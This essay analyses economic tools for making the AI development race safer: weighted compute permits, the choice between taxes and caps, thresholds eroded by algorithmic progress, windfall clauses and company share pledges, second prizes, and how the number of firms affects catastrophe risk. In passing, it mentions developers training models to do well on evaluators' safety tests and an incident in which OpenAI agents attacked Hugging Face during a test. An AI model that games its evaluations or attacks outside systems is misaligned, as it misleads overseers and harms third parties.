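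Suppose, for example, that a training run takes 50 units of compute and a permit costs $10 million. A developer with a risk weight of 1.5 needs 75 permits, which cost $750 million. With a weight of 0.8, it needs only 40, which cost $400 million. Unlike a plain tax on compute, the weighted permits therefore give the developer a financial reason to adopt better safeguards, as long as they cost less than the $350 million it would save.

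This incentive is much too small for the most expensive precautions. The $20 billion precaution from the earlier examples would save its developer only $5 billion in expected losses. If it also reduced the developer's weight from 1.5 to 0.8 on a 50-unit run, each permit would have to cost more than about $430 million to make up the other $15 billion.

A drawback of the weights is that total compute can grow even if the regulator issues no more permits. If the regulator issues 100 permits and every developer has a weight of 1.5, they can use about 67 units of compute in total. If they all improve their safeguards and get a weight of 0.8, the same permits allow 125 units, nearly twice as much.

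Whether this is a fault depends on how accurate the weights are. If a unit of compute weighted 0.8 is about half as dangerous as one weighted 1.5, then 125 units of the safer kind carry about the same total danger as 67 of the other. The system would then be capping danger, and compute could safely grow. But if evaluators assigned 0.8 when the right weight was 1.2, the total danger would be 50% higher than the regulator intended.

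The regulator could forbid weights below 1, so that 100 permits never allowed more than 100 units. It could also issue fewer permits as the average weight fell. Each developer would still want a lower weight for itself, but if there were only a few developers, each would notice that its own improvement reduced the supply of permits.

Without an adjustment like this, the incentive to be safe could disappear as developers become safer. Suppose developers wanted only 110 units in total. At a risk weight of 0.8, they would need 88 of the 100 permits, leaving 12 unused. The permit price would fall toward zero, so a low risk weight would save a developer almost nothing.

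### A cap on running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market with different goals, reducing the energy that AI uses and helping smaller companies compete. Its permits, called AI Allowances, would limit the power that companies use to run finished models for customers. Bornstein and Bedi exclude training because they think a cap on it would be unrealistic and would damage research.

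Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the amount of computation the company does, and the benchmark is the electricity an efficient company would use per computation. The regulator could lower the assistance factor to penalize companies for breaking the rules or acting like monopolists. A company that beat the benchmark would have allowances left over, which it could sell or save for later years. This limit is looser than Christoph's cap because a company that doubled its computation would in time get twice as many allowances.

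Bornstein and Bedi also model how trading affects a company's decisions. A company that uses *x* units of computation pays *a* for each, and more computation improves its models at a rate that depends on *k*. Without permits, its best choice is

*x* = (*k* / *a*)^(1/(*k* + 1)).

If permits trade at a price of *b*, its best choice falls to

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

With *k* at 1, a permit price three times the cost of computation halves the amount the company uses. The number of free permits doesn't appear in the formula because a company gives up the money it could have made by selling a permit whenever it uses one, however many it has. Free permits therefore discourage computation as much as auctioned ones, but the companies keep money that an auction would have raised for the public. The model takes the permit price as given, so it can't show how tight a cap would have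 to be to produce that price.

A cap on serving customers would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on experimental models in a test.

### When a cap is better than a tax

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a government should fix the price of something harmful and when it should fix the quantity. The choice matters only because the government doesn't know exactly how much companies value compute. If it did, it could set a tax that produced any total amount of compute use it wanted.

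Suppose the government wants developers to use 100 units of compute and expects a tax of $10 million a unit to achieve this. (These figures are also invented.) If developers value compute more than the government expected, they might use 130 units under the tax, whereas a cap would hold them to 100 and the price of a permit would rise to $16 million.

If every unit does $10 million of expected harm, the tax gives the better result. The extra 30 units are worth $13 million each to developers on average, so the cap gives up a net benefit of $90 million. But if each additional unit does more harm than the last, the extra units may not be worth having. Weitzman's general result is that the tax beats the cap by

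surprise² × (*c* − *h*) / (2 × *c*²).

The surprise is the difference between what developers will pay for a unit and what the government expected. The term *c* is how quickly the value of another unit falls as developers use more, and *h* is how quickly the harm from another unit rises. In the example, the surprise is $6 million, *c* is $0.2 million and *h* is zero, which gives $90 million. If *h* were $0.5 million, the result would be −$135 million, and a negative result means the cap is better. This happens whenever *h* is larger than *c*.

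The case for a cap is strongest when harm jumps at a threshold. Suppose training is harmless up to a total of 110 units, but anything more causes a $50 billion disaster. A cap of 100 units would prevent the disaster, while a tax that let developers reach 130 would not.

The less people know about where the threshold is, the weaker this argument for a cap becomes. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 1,100 units, each additional unit in that range adds a 0.1% chance of disaster, or $50 million in expected harm. A tax works best in this case because every unit adds the same expected harm. If researchers narrowed the range to 100–120 units, each additional unit would add $2.5 billion in expected harm, and the government would have good reason to hold the total at 100.

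Weitzman's comparison assumes that the government sets the tax or the cap once. A regulator could instead release permits in small batches and have evaluators test the new models before releasing more. A tax would give it less precise control over how much training happens between tests. This favors a cap even when the threshold is unknown, as long as the tests give some warning before developers cross it.

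The threshold might also depend more on the size of a single run than on the industry's total. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so it doesn't matter who buys the permits. But one training run of 100 units could produce a far more dangerous model than ten runs of 10 units each, even though both require 100 permits at a risk weight of 1. Trading makes the large run easier because one developer can buy permits from the others. To prevent this, the regulator could limit the size of any one run with a direct rule or increase the risk weight for larger runs.

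### Whether compute measures danger

Evidence that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggests that compute is a poor measure of danger. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A permit system that started at 10²⁶, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would have missed these models.

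Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects a 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

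How long a lower threshold would last depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests of AI ability to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe. This gave a *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

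At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now and fall below Anthropic's proposed threshold after about 15 months. The estimate is very uncertain, since results based on different Llama generations range from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. At the top of that range, the same model would fall below that threshold in less than seven months.

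*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, and uses an older estimate of 3 times a year for algorithms. Even at these slower rates, the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold each year, so a regulator would have to monitor smaller and smaller runs by more and more organizations.

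A cap that froze training compute would slow progress but wouldn't stop it. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improve by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year with compute held constant, so slightly more than half the progress would continue. Their range for that estimate is 0.1 to 0.5, so a freeze could remove most of the progress or very little of it.

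A cap could also change how fast algorithms improve. Developers need compute to test new methods, so a cap that covered their experiments would slow this work. But scarcity gives them a reason to use compute more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find cheaper ways to train and run models. They count this as a success because their aim is efficiency. If a regulator's aim is to limit dangerous capabilities, the same effect is a problem, because the cap would encourage research that makes the cap obsolete.

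Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) described Anthropic's figures as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic had spoken only of most of its models. The strongest ones may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, a cap could still hold back the most capable models, even as runs too small for it to cover reach last year's capabilities. That would help against dangers that only the newest models pose, but it would do little about dangerous capabilities that earlier models already had.

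*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges that models trained with little compute may be risky and that some trained with a great deal may not be. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny, and updating it over time. A permit system relies on compute more heavily, because what a developer pays depends on how much compute it uses. Christoph's risk weights would correct for the mismatch between compute and risk, but they would bring back the subjective judgments that measuring compute was supposed to avoid.

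Regulators could instead limit loss in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Pretraining loss is closely related to the perplexity measure that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed. Limiting it would account for improvements in pretraining algorithms, but not for what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore push developers toward reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A permit system would have to count the compute from both stages.

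### Split training runs

Developers could also avoid permits by splitting a large run into smaller ones, a problem that Christoph acknowledges. Suppose only runs above 10 units need permits. A developer planning a 50-unit run could stop after 9 units, call the result a finished model, and start a "new" run from it. Six such runs would produce the 50-unit model without any permits, saving the developer $750 million at a risk weight of 1.5.

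The regulator could respond by counting all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used for its earlier versions. That is harder when a developer trains one model on the output of another, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the final training run doesn't reflect all the compute behind them.

Christoph proposes random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If auditors caught one split run in five, the fine would have to exceed $3.75 billion to deter the developer in this example. A start-up couldn't pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would limit fines just as it limits damages.

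Permits for hardware would make splitting pointless. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for an international agreement to slow AI development, companies would bid for permits to build compute or robots and could trade them freely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this system to a tax on capital that is harder to evade because companies pay before they build anything. However, a hospital that wanted chips to analyze medical scans would have to compete for the same permits, and a careless developer would pay as much per chip as a careful one.

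### Hoarding

A rich developer could buy permits just to keep them from its competitors. Suppose a rival needs 40 permits to train a model that would take $5 billion of profit from the leader. If permits sell for $10 million each, the leader can buy those 40 for $400 million, leave them unused and be $4.6 billion better off. Like shared liability that deters newcomers, this might ease the race while weakening competition, but it wouldn't make the leader's own model any safer.

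The regulator could limit how many permits one company may hold, or make unused permits expire. Expiry would give a developer that would otherwise have waited a reason to start training before the deadline. But letting companies save permits, as Bornstein and Bedi would, is dangerous when the permits are for training runs, because a developer that saved 20 permits a year for five years could use all 100 in one enormous run.

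How the government first distributes permits affects the race too. Many carbon markets give permits away, partly to stop companies from moving to places with looser rules. Under one method, grandfathering, each company gets permits for a fraction of its past emissions. If AI developers expected this, they would have a reason to train more before the system began. If permits covered 90% of past compute, each extra unit used before the start would earn a developer permits worth $9 million.

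An auction avoids this and raises money. Selling 100 permits at $10 million each would raise $1 billion, which Christoph would spend on auditors, testing facilities and safety work in countries that lack them. But auctions would make it harder for small developers to take part and give the richest ones an advantage from the start.

### Disputes over risk weights

On a 50-unit run, each 0.1 reduction in risk weight is worth $50 million to the developer. The developer could earn a lower weight with better safeguards, but it could also hire lawyers to challenge the evaluators or train its model to do well on their tests. If developers chose their own evaluators, they could look for lenient ones, as with private inspectors.

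Evaluators would also have to set the weight before the model existed, when they could examine the developer's security and record but couldn't test what the model would do. The regulator could charge the high weight first and give a refund if tests of the finished model justified a lower one. The developer in the example would pay for 75 permits and get back the cost of 35 if its weight fell to 0.8. Bornstein and Bedi mention a similar idea, in which AI companies pay a deposit and recover it with interest if their model causes no safety problems within a set period.

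Developers would also argue about which compute should count. If they needed permits for safety training and testing, the system would discourage that work, as a compute tax would. If that work were exempt, they could relabel ordinary training as safety work, as they could to claim a tax credit.

Christoph compares the weights to banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier investments. Bank regulators also have to deal with gaming and imperfect measurement, and Christoph concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than none. But the banking rules also made it cheaper for banks to buy some investments that turned out to be dangerous. They required less capital against investments with high credit ratings, including some of the mortgage investments that the rating agencies cut to junk in 2008. Flawed risk weights could similarly set a lower permit price for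 dangerous training runs than for safer ones, which a flat price would avoid.

### What Europe's carbon market suggests

Setting the cap is difficult even when everyone agrees on what to measure. The EU issued too many carbon permits at first, and by 2007 they were almost worthless. Christoph recounts how critics said the experiment had failed, but regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by about 47%. Recessions and subsidies for renewable energy also contributed to the fall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* notes that trading systems now cover about a quarter of the world's emissions, but steep cuts haven't followed.

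An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Developers know far more than the regulator about how much compute they plan to use, and they would gain by exaggerating their needs when it set the cap. A minimum price would limit the damage. If the regulator refused to sell permits for less than $5 million, the better safeguards in the example would save $175 million even when there were too many permits. The regulator could also hold permits back when too many went unused, as the EU has done since 2019.

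A compute cap would be harder to correct later than Europe's carbon cap was. Europe had years to fix its market, and a ton of carbon dioxide did as much damage at the end as at the beginning. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then two years from now one unit of compute will achieve what takes 36 units today. To stop capabilities from rising, a regulator that issued 100 permits this year could issue only about 17 next year and 3 the year after.

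The regulator couldn't tell from the permit price that the cap had become too loose. In Europe, the price crashed when there were too many permits, which made the problem obvious. But AI developers might keep paying high prices for every available permit even as each one allowed them to train a more dangerous model. The regulator would itself have to measure algorithmic progress and reduce the cap to match. With the range Ho and colleagues give, that could mean leaving next year's supply at 100 permits or cutting it to two.

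## Pledges to share the winner's profits

Taxes and permits make racing more expensive. Developers could also make losing less costly by promising in advance that whoever wins will share the profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract that would legally require any company that signed it to give away part of its profits if AI ever made it extraordinarily rich.

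These pledges were originally meant to promote fairness rather than safety. O'Keefe and colleagues feared that AI could put many people out of work while most of the gains went to the shareholders of a few companies. They also support taxing such gains, but national taxes would mostly benefit citizens of the winner's own country, while a private contract could send money anywhere. In a talk also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "common good principle," which holds that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity.

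### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as a yearly profit of roughly 1% or more of world economic output. Their example clause works like income tax brackets.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket. In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, nearly 2% of projected world output. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

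The 1% bracket would raise little money, but it would let everyone test the arrangement while the stakes were low. A company that had made small payments would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the promise seriously.

Companies might sign because a distant and unlikely payment costs little today. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1% chance of reaching those profits by 2060, which would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounting future costs by 10% a year, they estimate that the promise would cost about $650 million today. In return, the company might win goodwill from customers, recruit staff more easily and face less political pressure to tax or nationalize it. But the promise becomes more expensive as the windfall becomes more likely, so O'Keefe and colleagues think companies would have to sign early.

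### How sharing profits could make the race safer

Bova and colleagues (2021) add a profit-sharing clause to the race model in which developers cut safety to get ahead. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. The parameter e_wc measures how little developers value the donations. It is 0 if they value a donated dollar as much as one they keep, and 1 if they place no value on donations.

Take the earlier example of two developers with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.6. Suppose the winner gives away half its prize and e_wc is 0.2, so developers value each donated dollar at 80 cents. If the AI system works, the winner gets 0.5 from the money it keeps and 0.4 from seeing the rest do good, or 0.9 in total. The loser would have had nothing without the clause, but it now gets 0.4, because it values the donations too. Losing therefore costs a developer 0.5 out of 0.9, or about 56%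 of the value of winning, instead of all of it. In general, the clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × e_wc).

With enmity at 0.56, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.36, up from 0.2. Across all possible leads, the average risk of disaster falls from 80% to about 64%, and each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.10 to about 0.23. The winner gives away half its prize, but the prize is much more likely to survive, and the loser also gets something.

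The size of this effect depends on how much developers care about where the money goes. The table shows the formulas' results when the winner donates half the profits.

| Value of e_wc | Enmity | Average disaster risk | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 1 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 64% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 76% | 0.08 |
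| 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.05 |

In the last row, the clause halves the winner's prize but makes the race no safer, because a developer that gets nothing from losing will still run almost any risk for half the prize. By the same reasoning, a tax on the winner's profits would reduce the danger in this model only if the developers valued what the government did with the money.

Giving the winner's profits to workers who lose their jobs, or to poor countries, may be the fairest use of a windfall, but a rival company's shareholders might value it very little. Paying the losing developers would do more to reduce the pressure to race, but it would be much less fair.

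The illustrative brackets are also too low to make much difference to safety. The company that earns $5 trillion gives away just under 10% of its profit. If e_wc is 0.2, sharing that much lowers the average risk only from 80% to about 78%.

A stronger clause can suit developers better than a weak one. When e_wc is 0.8, giving away half the prize leaves them slightly worse off than having no clause. If they promised to give away everything, neither would have any reason to race, so the risk would fall to zero and each would get 0.2 from the donations, twice its payoff without a clause. Bova and colleagues show that developers who don't yet know who is ahead gain from such a promise whenever e_wc is below

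1 − expected payoff without a clause.

Here the limit is 0.9. In a safer race, with enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the limit drops to about 0.4 because the developers already expect to do fairly well. Developers therefore find the clause most attractive when the race is most dangerous.

### Getting every developer to sign

If only one developer signed, its rival would get part of the benefit without promising anything, and would keep the whole prize if it won. Bova and colleagues suggest solving this with an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only if everyone else makes it too. For example, ten neighbors might each agree to pay $1,000 to repair a shared road, but only if all ten do. Nobody risks paying alone, so each neighbor only has to decide whether a repaired road is worth $1,000. Similarly, each developer would only have to decide whether a clause that bound everyone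 was better than no clause.

The drawback of requiring every developer to sign is that each one gets a veto. If four out of five sign, the pledge doesn't take effect, and the fifth can demand special terms. The contract also has to list the competitors in advance, so a start-up founded later could win without having promised anything. The developers could let the pledge take effect once four had signed, but then the fifth would keep all its profits if it won, and investors might prefer to invest in it.

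To address this last problem, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies donate shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on the profits. This would help companies that had signed the pledge attract investment, but it would leave less for the recipients.

They also point out that the more likely a company is to earn a windfall, the less willing it should be to sign. Promises from the companies most eager to sign may therefore matter least.

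Even developers that signed early might want to leave once they knew who was ahead. In the two-developer example, however, no leader would gain by scrapping the clause. With the largest possible lead, 0.6, a leader without the clause has a safety level of 0.6 and an expected payoff of 0.6. With the clause, that leader can choose complete safety and expect 0.9. For smaller leads, the clause mostly raises the leader's expected payoff by about 60%. Bova and colleagues find that this holds widely, and that developers often have more reason to sign once they know one another's positions.

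One exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions without a pledge, since it would give up profits for nothing. A leader may also want to weaken a strong clause. With a lead of 0.2 and e_wc at 0.2, giving away 83% of the prize is enough to let the leader take full precautions, so a leader that had promised to give away everything would ask to give away less. It would still prefer the original promise to none.

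All this assumes that the promise binds the winner. In the example, a developer that has already won gets 0.9 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. If its rival expects it not to pay, the promise gives the rival less reason to hold back. If both developers think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will pay, the promise is equivalent to a reliable promise of a quarter of the prize, and the average risk is about 75% instead of 64%.

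### Whether the winner would pay

The clause would come due only when the company that owed the money had become one of the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could defeat any lawsuit, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. They think a careful contract could block the simpler forms of evasion:

- A company might move its profits to a **subsidiary**, so the clause should cover the whole corporate group.
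- It might pay the profits out as **dividends**, but US law already requires a company to allow for its debts first.
- It might **sell its AI** to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would itself count as profit.

The contract could also require the company to pay the recipients' legal fees and give them access to any AI system that would help the company in court. But these terms are useful only if courts can still make the winner obey them, which no contract can guarantee.

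A company can also revise its promise long before it wins. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a business to raise money from investors and limited how much they could earn. According to OpenAI (2019), the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited these caps as a precedent for their clause.

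The caps were flexible. OpenAI negotiated them separately with each later investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now." *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years.

In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the caps and gave all its owners ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

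This changed how the nonprofit's income depends on the company's success. The table assumes that the old caps limited investors and employees to a combined $500 billion, though the real total was never public. It compares what the nonprofit would have received under those caps with what it would get from its 26% stake, excluding the warrant.

| Total value for the owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
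|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit now gets more from a moderate success but, unless the warrant makes up the difference, less from an enormous one, which is the case a windfall clause is meant for. Investors also have more to gain from an extreme victory than they did under the caps. In the race model, that is a reason to take more risks.

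OpenAI wrote in its 2019 announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes," which left room for the later restructuring. The company says its new structure helps it raise capital, and Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring deal lifted long-standing restrictions on fundraising.

It also mattered who would receive the excess profits. The nonprofit that was due them also controlled the company, and after the restructuring all but one of its directors sat on the company's board. Nobody with a claim to the money was independent of the people who wanted to change the terms. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had some power, and *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article by a freelance journalist, reports that they approved the plan only with conditions. After nearly a year of talks with them, the nonprofit kept control of the company but lost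 the profit caps.

A windfall clause would be harder to revise if the recipients were independent of every developer and had the right to sue. Rival developers could have that right as well, since they would have slowed down partly because of the promise.

### Whether developers are racing for money

Bova and colleagues assume that a winner can give away part of its prize. They say the prize could be market share or economic power instead of profit, but those are harder to share. If half of what a developer wants is something it can't donate, such as fame or control over how people use AI, then giving away half its profits shares only a quarter of the prize. The average risk in the example is then again about 75%. If the winner also has only a 50% chance of paying, the risk is about 78%, close to the 80% without any clause.

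O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares the profits from AI but leaves control in private hands. They recommend that any donated stock carry no voting rights, partly to avoid legal problems. A company that fears what a rival would do with advanced AI would therefore get little reassurance from a share of the rival's earnings.

The clause also does nothing to make developers pay for harm to outsiders.

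### Pledges in 2026

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that this and earlier pledges would together devote about 20% of the company's shares to what Anthropic calls the public good. The co-founders had already promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026).

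Like the windfall clause, Anthropic's plan allows the donations to grow with the company's success. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the board could, but would not have to, give the fund a further 2% stake each time Anthropic's value grew by another 50% from a set starting point.

Giving shares has one clear advantage over promising profits, because shares can have value before a company is profitable. Anthropic still burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), so a share of its profits might be worth nothing for years, but its shares already have a market price. Anthropic (2026) announced that in November it sold about $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each in its initial public offering.

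The pledge would do little on its own to reduce unsafe competition. If both developers in the example gave away 20% of the prize and e_wc was 0.2, the average risk would fall from 80% to 76%. Anthropic's rivals have not made a matching pledge, and Anthropic's pledge doesn't depend on them making one.

A rival would also find it hard to know how much it would value the donations. Anthropic has named workers who lose their jobs to AI as one possible focus but has not said who will choose the recipients. The fund will be a limited-liability company, which, unlike a charitable foundation, has no minimum annual payout and can disclose less about its spending. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was closer to an intention than "an act now." Anthropic also has public shareholders to satisfy, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue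 humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the company's filing for the share sale left it "wiggle room" on its promise to put humanity first.

Other companies' proposals are further from a windfall clause. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. If a law made every AI company contribute, no developer could refuse to take part, but the fund would make developers more careful only if they valued those payments. Elon Musk has promised to give one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America," according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

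The companies present these plans as ways to spread wealth, not to slow the race. The timing suggests they also want goodwill, which O'Keefe and colleagues expected to be a main reason for signing. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that Anthropic made its pledge as public opinion was turning against AI.

### Second prizes and public purchasing

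A government could narrow the gap between winning and losing by paying the runner-up. In the two-developer example, a second prize worth a quarter of the first lowers enmity from 1 to 0.75, and the average risk from 80% to about 73%. The prize doesn't depend on the winner keeping a promise, but taxpayers would have to fund it.

A second prize could also draw more money into the race. Bova and colleagues mention a model by Naudé and Dimitri that treats the race as a contest in which each team decides how much research to pay for. A team's chance of success is

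*a* × own research / (*b* + all teams' research),

where *a* is the highest chance its technology allows and *b* is how hard the problem is. Each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible without expecting to lose money. If a unit of research costs a fraction *c* of the prize, a team can break even only while the total amount of research is no more than *a*/*c* − *b*. The team with the highest limit therefore does so much research that nobody else can afford to compete.

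Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, each unit of research costs $5 billion and *b* is 2. The leader's *a* is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.3. Their limits are then 6 units and 4 units, so the leader buys 6 units for $30 billion and the rival stays out. The table shows how different policies would change the leader's decision. The last row is for a leader that is one and a half times as likely to reach an intermediate result, which earns the second prize, as to win the first prize.

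| Policy | Leader's spending | Chance that it wins the first prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 billion | 30% |
| 50% tax on the prize | $10 billion | 20% |
| 75% tax on the prize | Nothing | None |
| Second prize of $25 billion | $45 billion | 33% |

Naudé and Dimitri recommend a tax that rises with the danger of the winning system, up to 100% for the most dangerous. This would discourage unsafe research most, but the government would need to judge how dangerous a system was, which is also the difficulty with a Pigouvian tax.

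They also favor second prizes, even though these increase spending. They argue that a more expensive race leaves room for fewer teams. The government could offer the prize by promising to buy advanced systems that fall short of a decisive breakthrough. It could then write safety requirements into the contracts and encourage teams to work together.

In this model, a leader that wanted profit more than victory would stop spending before its break-even point. In the example, it would buy only 1.5 units of research, and the rival would enter and buy 2.5. Together they would spend $20 billion, less than the $30 billion that a leader determined to win would spend alone, but two teams would be racing instead of one.

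The two models give conflicting results on second prizes because they cover different choices. Developers in the model Bova and colleagues use have fixed resources and choose how careful to be, while those in Naudé and Dimitri's model choose how much to spend, and safety is not part of the decision. A real second prize could both make each developer more careful and bring powerful AI sooner. The government could limit the acceleration by keeping the prize small, and encourage more care by paying the runner-up only if its own system met a safety standard.

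## Mergers, joint projects and shared ownership

A profit pledge or a second prize reduces how much a developer loses by not finishing first. A merger does more, because the same owners benefit whichever laboratory wins, and fewer developers remain in the race. Regulators in most industries would object, since competition keeps prices down and makes firms work harder to please customers. In an AI race, competition can also push firms to take more risks, so a merger that improves safety may be the kind that competition law is meant to prevent.

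### Why more firms can mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its system causes a disaster that would hurt every firm. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely.

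The model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain if somebody builds AGI. With more firms than that, each expects to lose on average, but they all keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer the disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each firm chooses what share of its budget to spend on speed, and that share is also the chance that its system causes a disaster. Winning is worth 1 to a firm, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to everyone. Firms value a payoff about 10% less for each year they wait. A firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to build AGI, or one year if its budget were ten times as large. The table shows the results.

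| Firms | Disaster risk, small budgets | Disaster risk, large budgets | What AGI is worth to each firm, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −0.14 |

The critical number here is three. With five firms and large budgets, each has about a 14% chance of winning safely and a 28% chance of suffering a disaster. A firm that dropped out would give up the 14% and still face nearly all of the 28%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it, and why they ask for rules that would bind their rivals too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and finds that even a worse disaster wouldn't make rivals wait to deploy. They suffer the same harm whoever causes it, so it cancels out of their decision about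 timing.

In the Chicago model, larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. The example suggests why. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of winning and also brings AGI sooner. Two firms both benefit from an earlier date, but large budgets make AGI arrive soon anyway, so they gain less from hurrying and shift money to safety. With five firms, an earlier date is bad for all of them, so they spend a little less on speed than they otherwise would. Large budgets weaken that restraint because one firm's caution can no longer delay AGI by much.

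Restricting compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

### Whether two rivals are safer than five

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that the number of laboratories affects risk much more than in the example above. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It assumes that three racing laboratories spend half their compute on making models more capable and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two laboratories the risk falls to 53%, and with four it rises to 81%.

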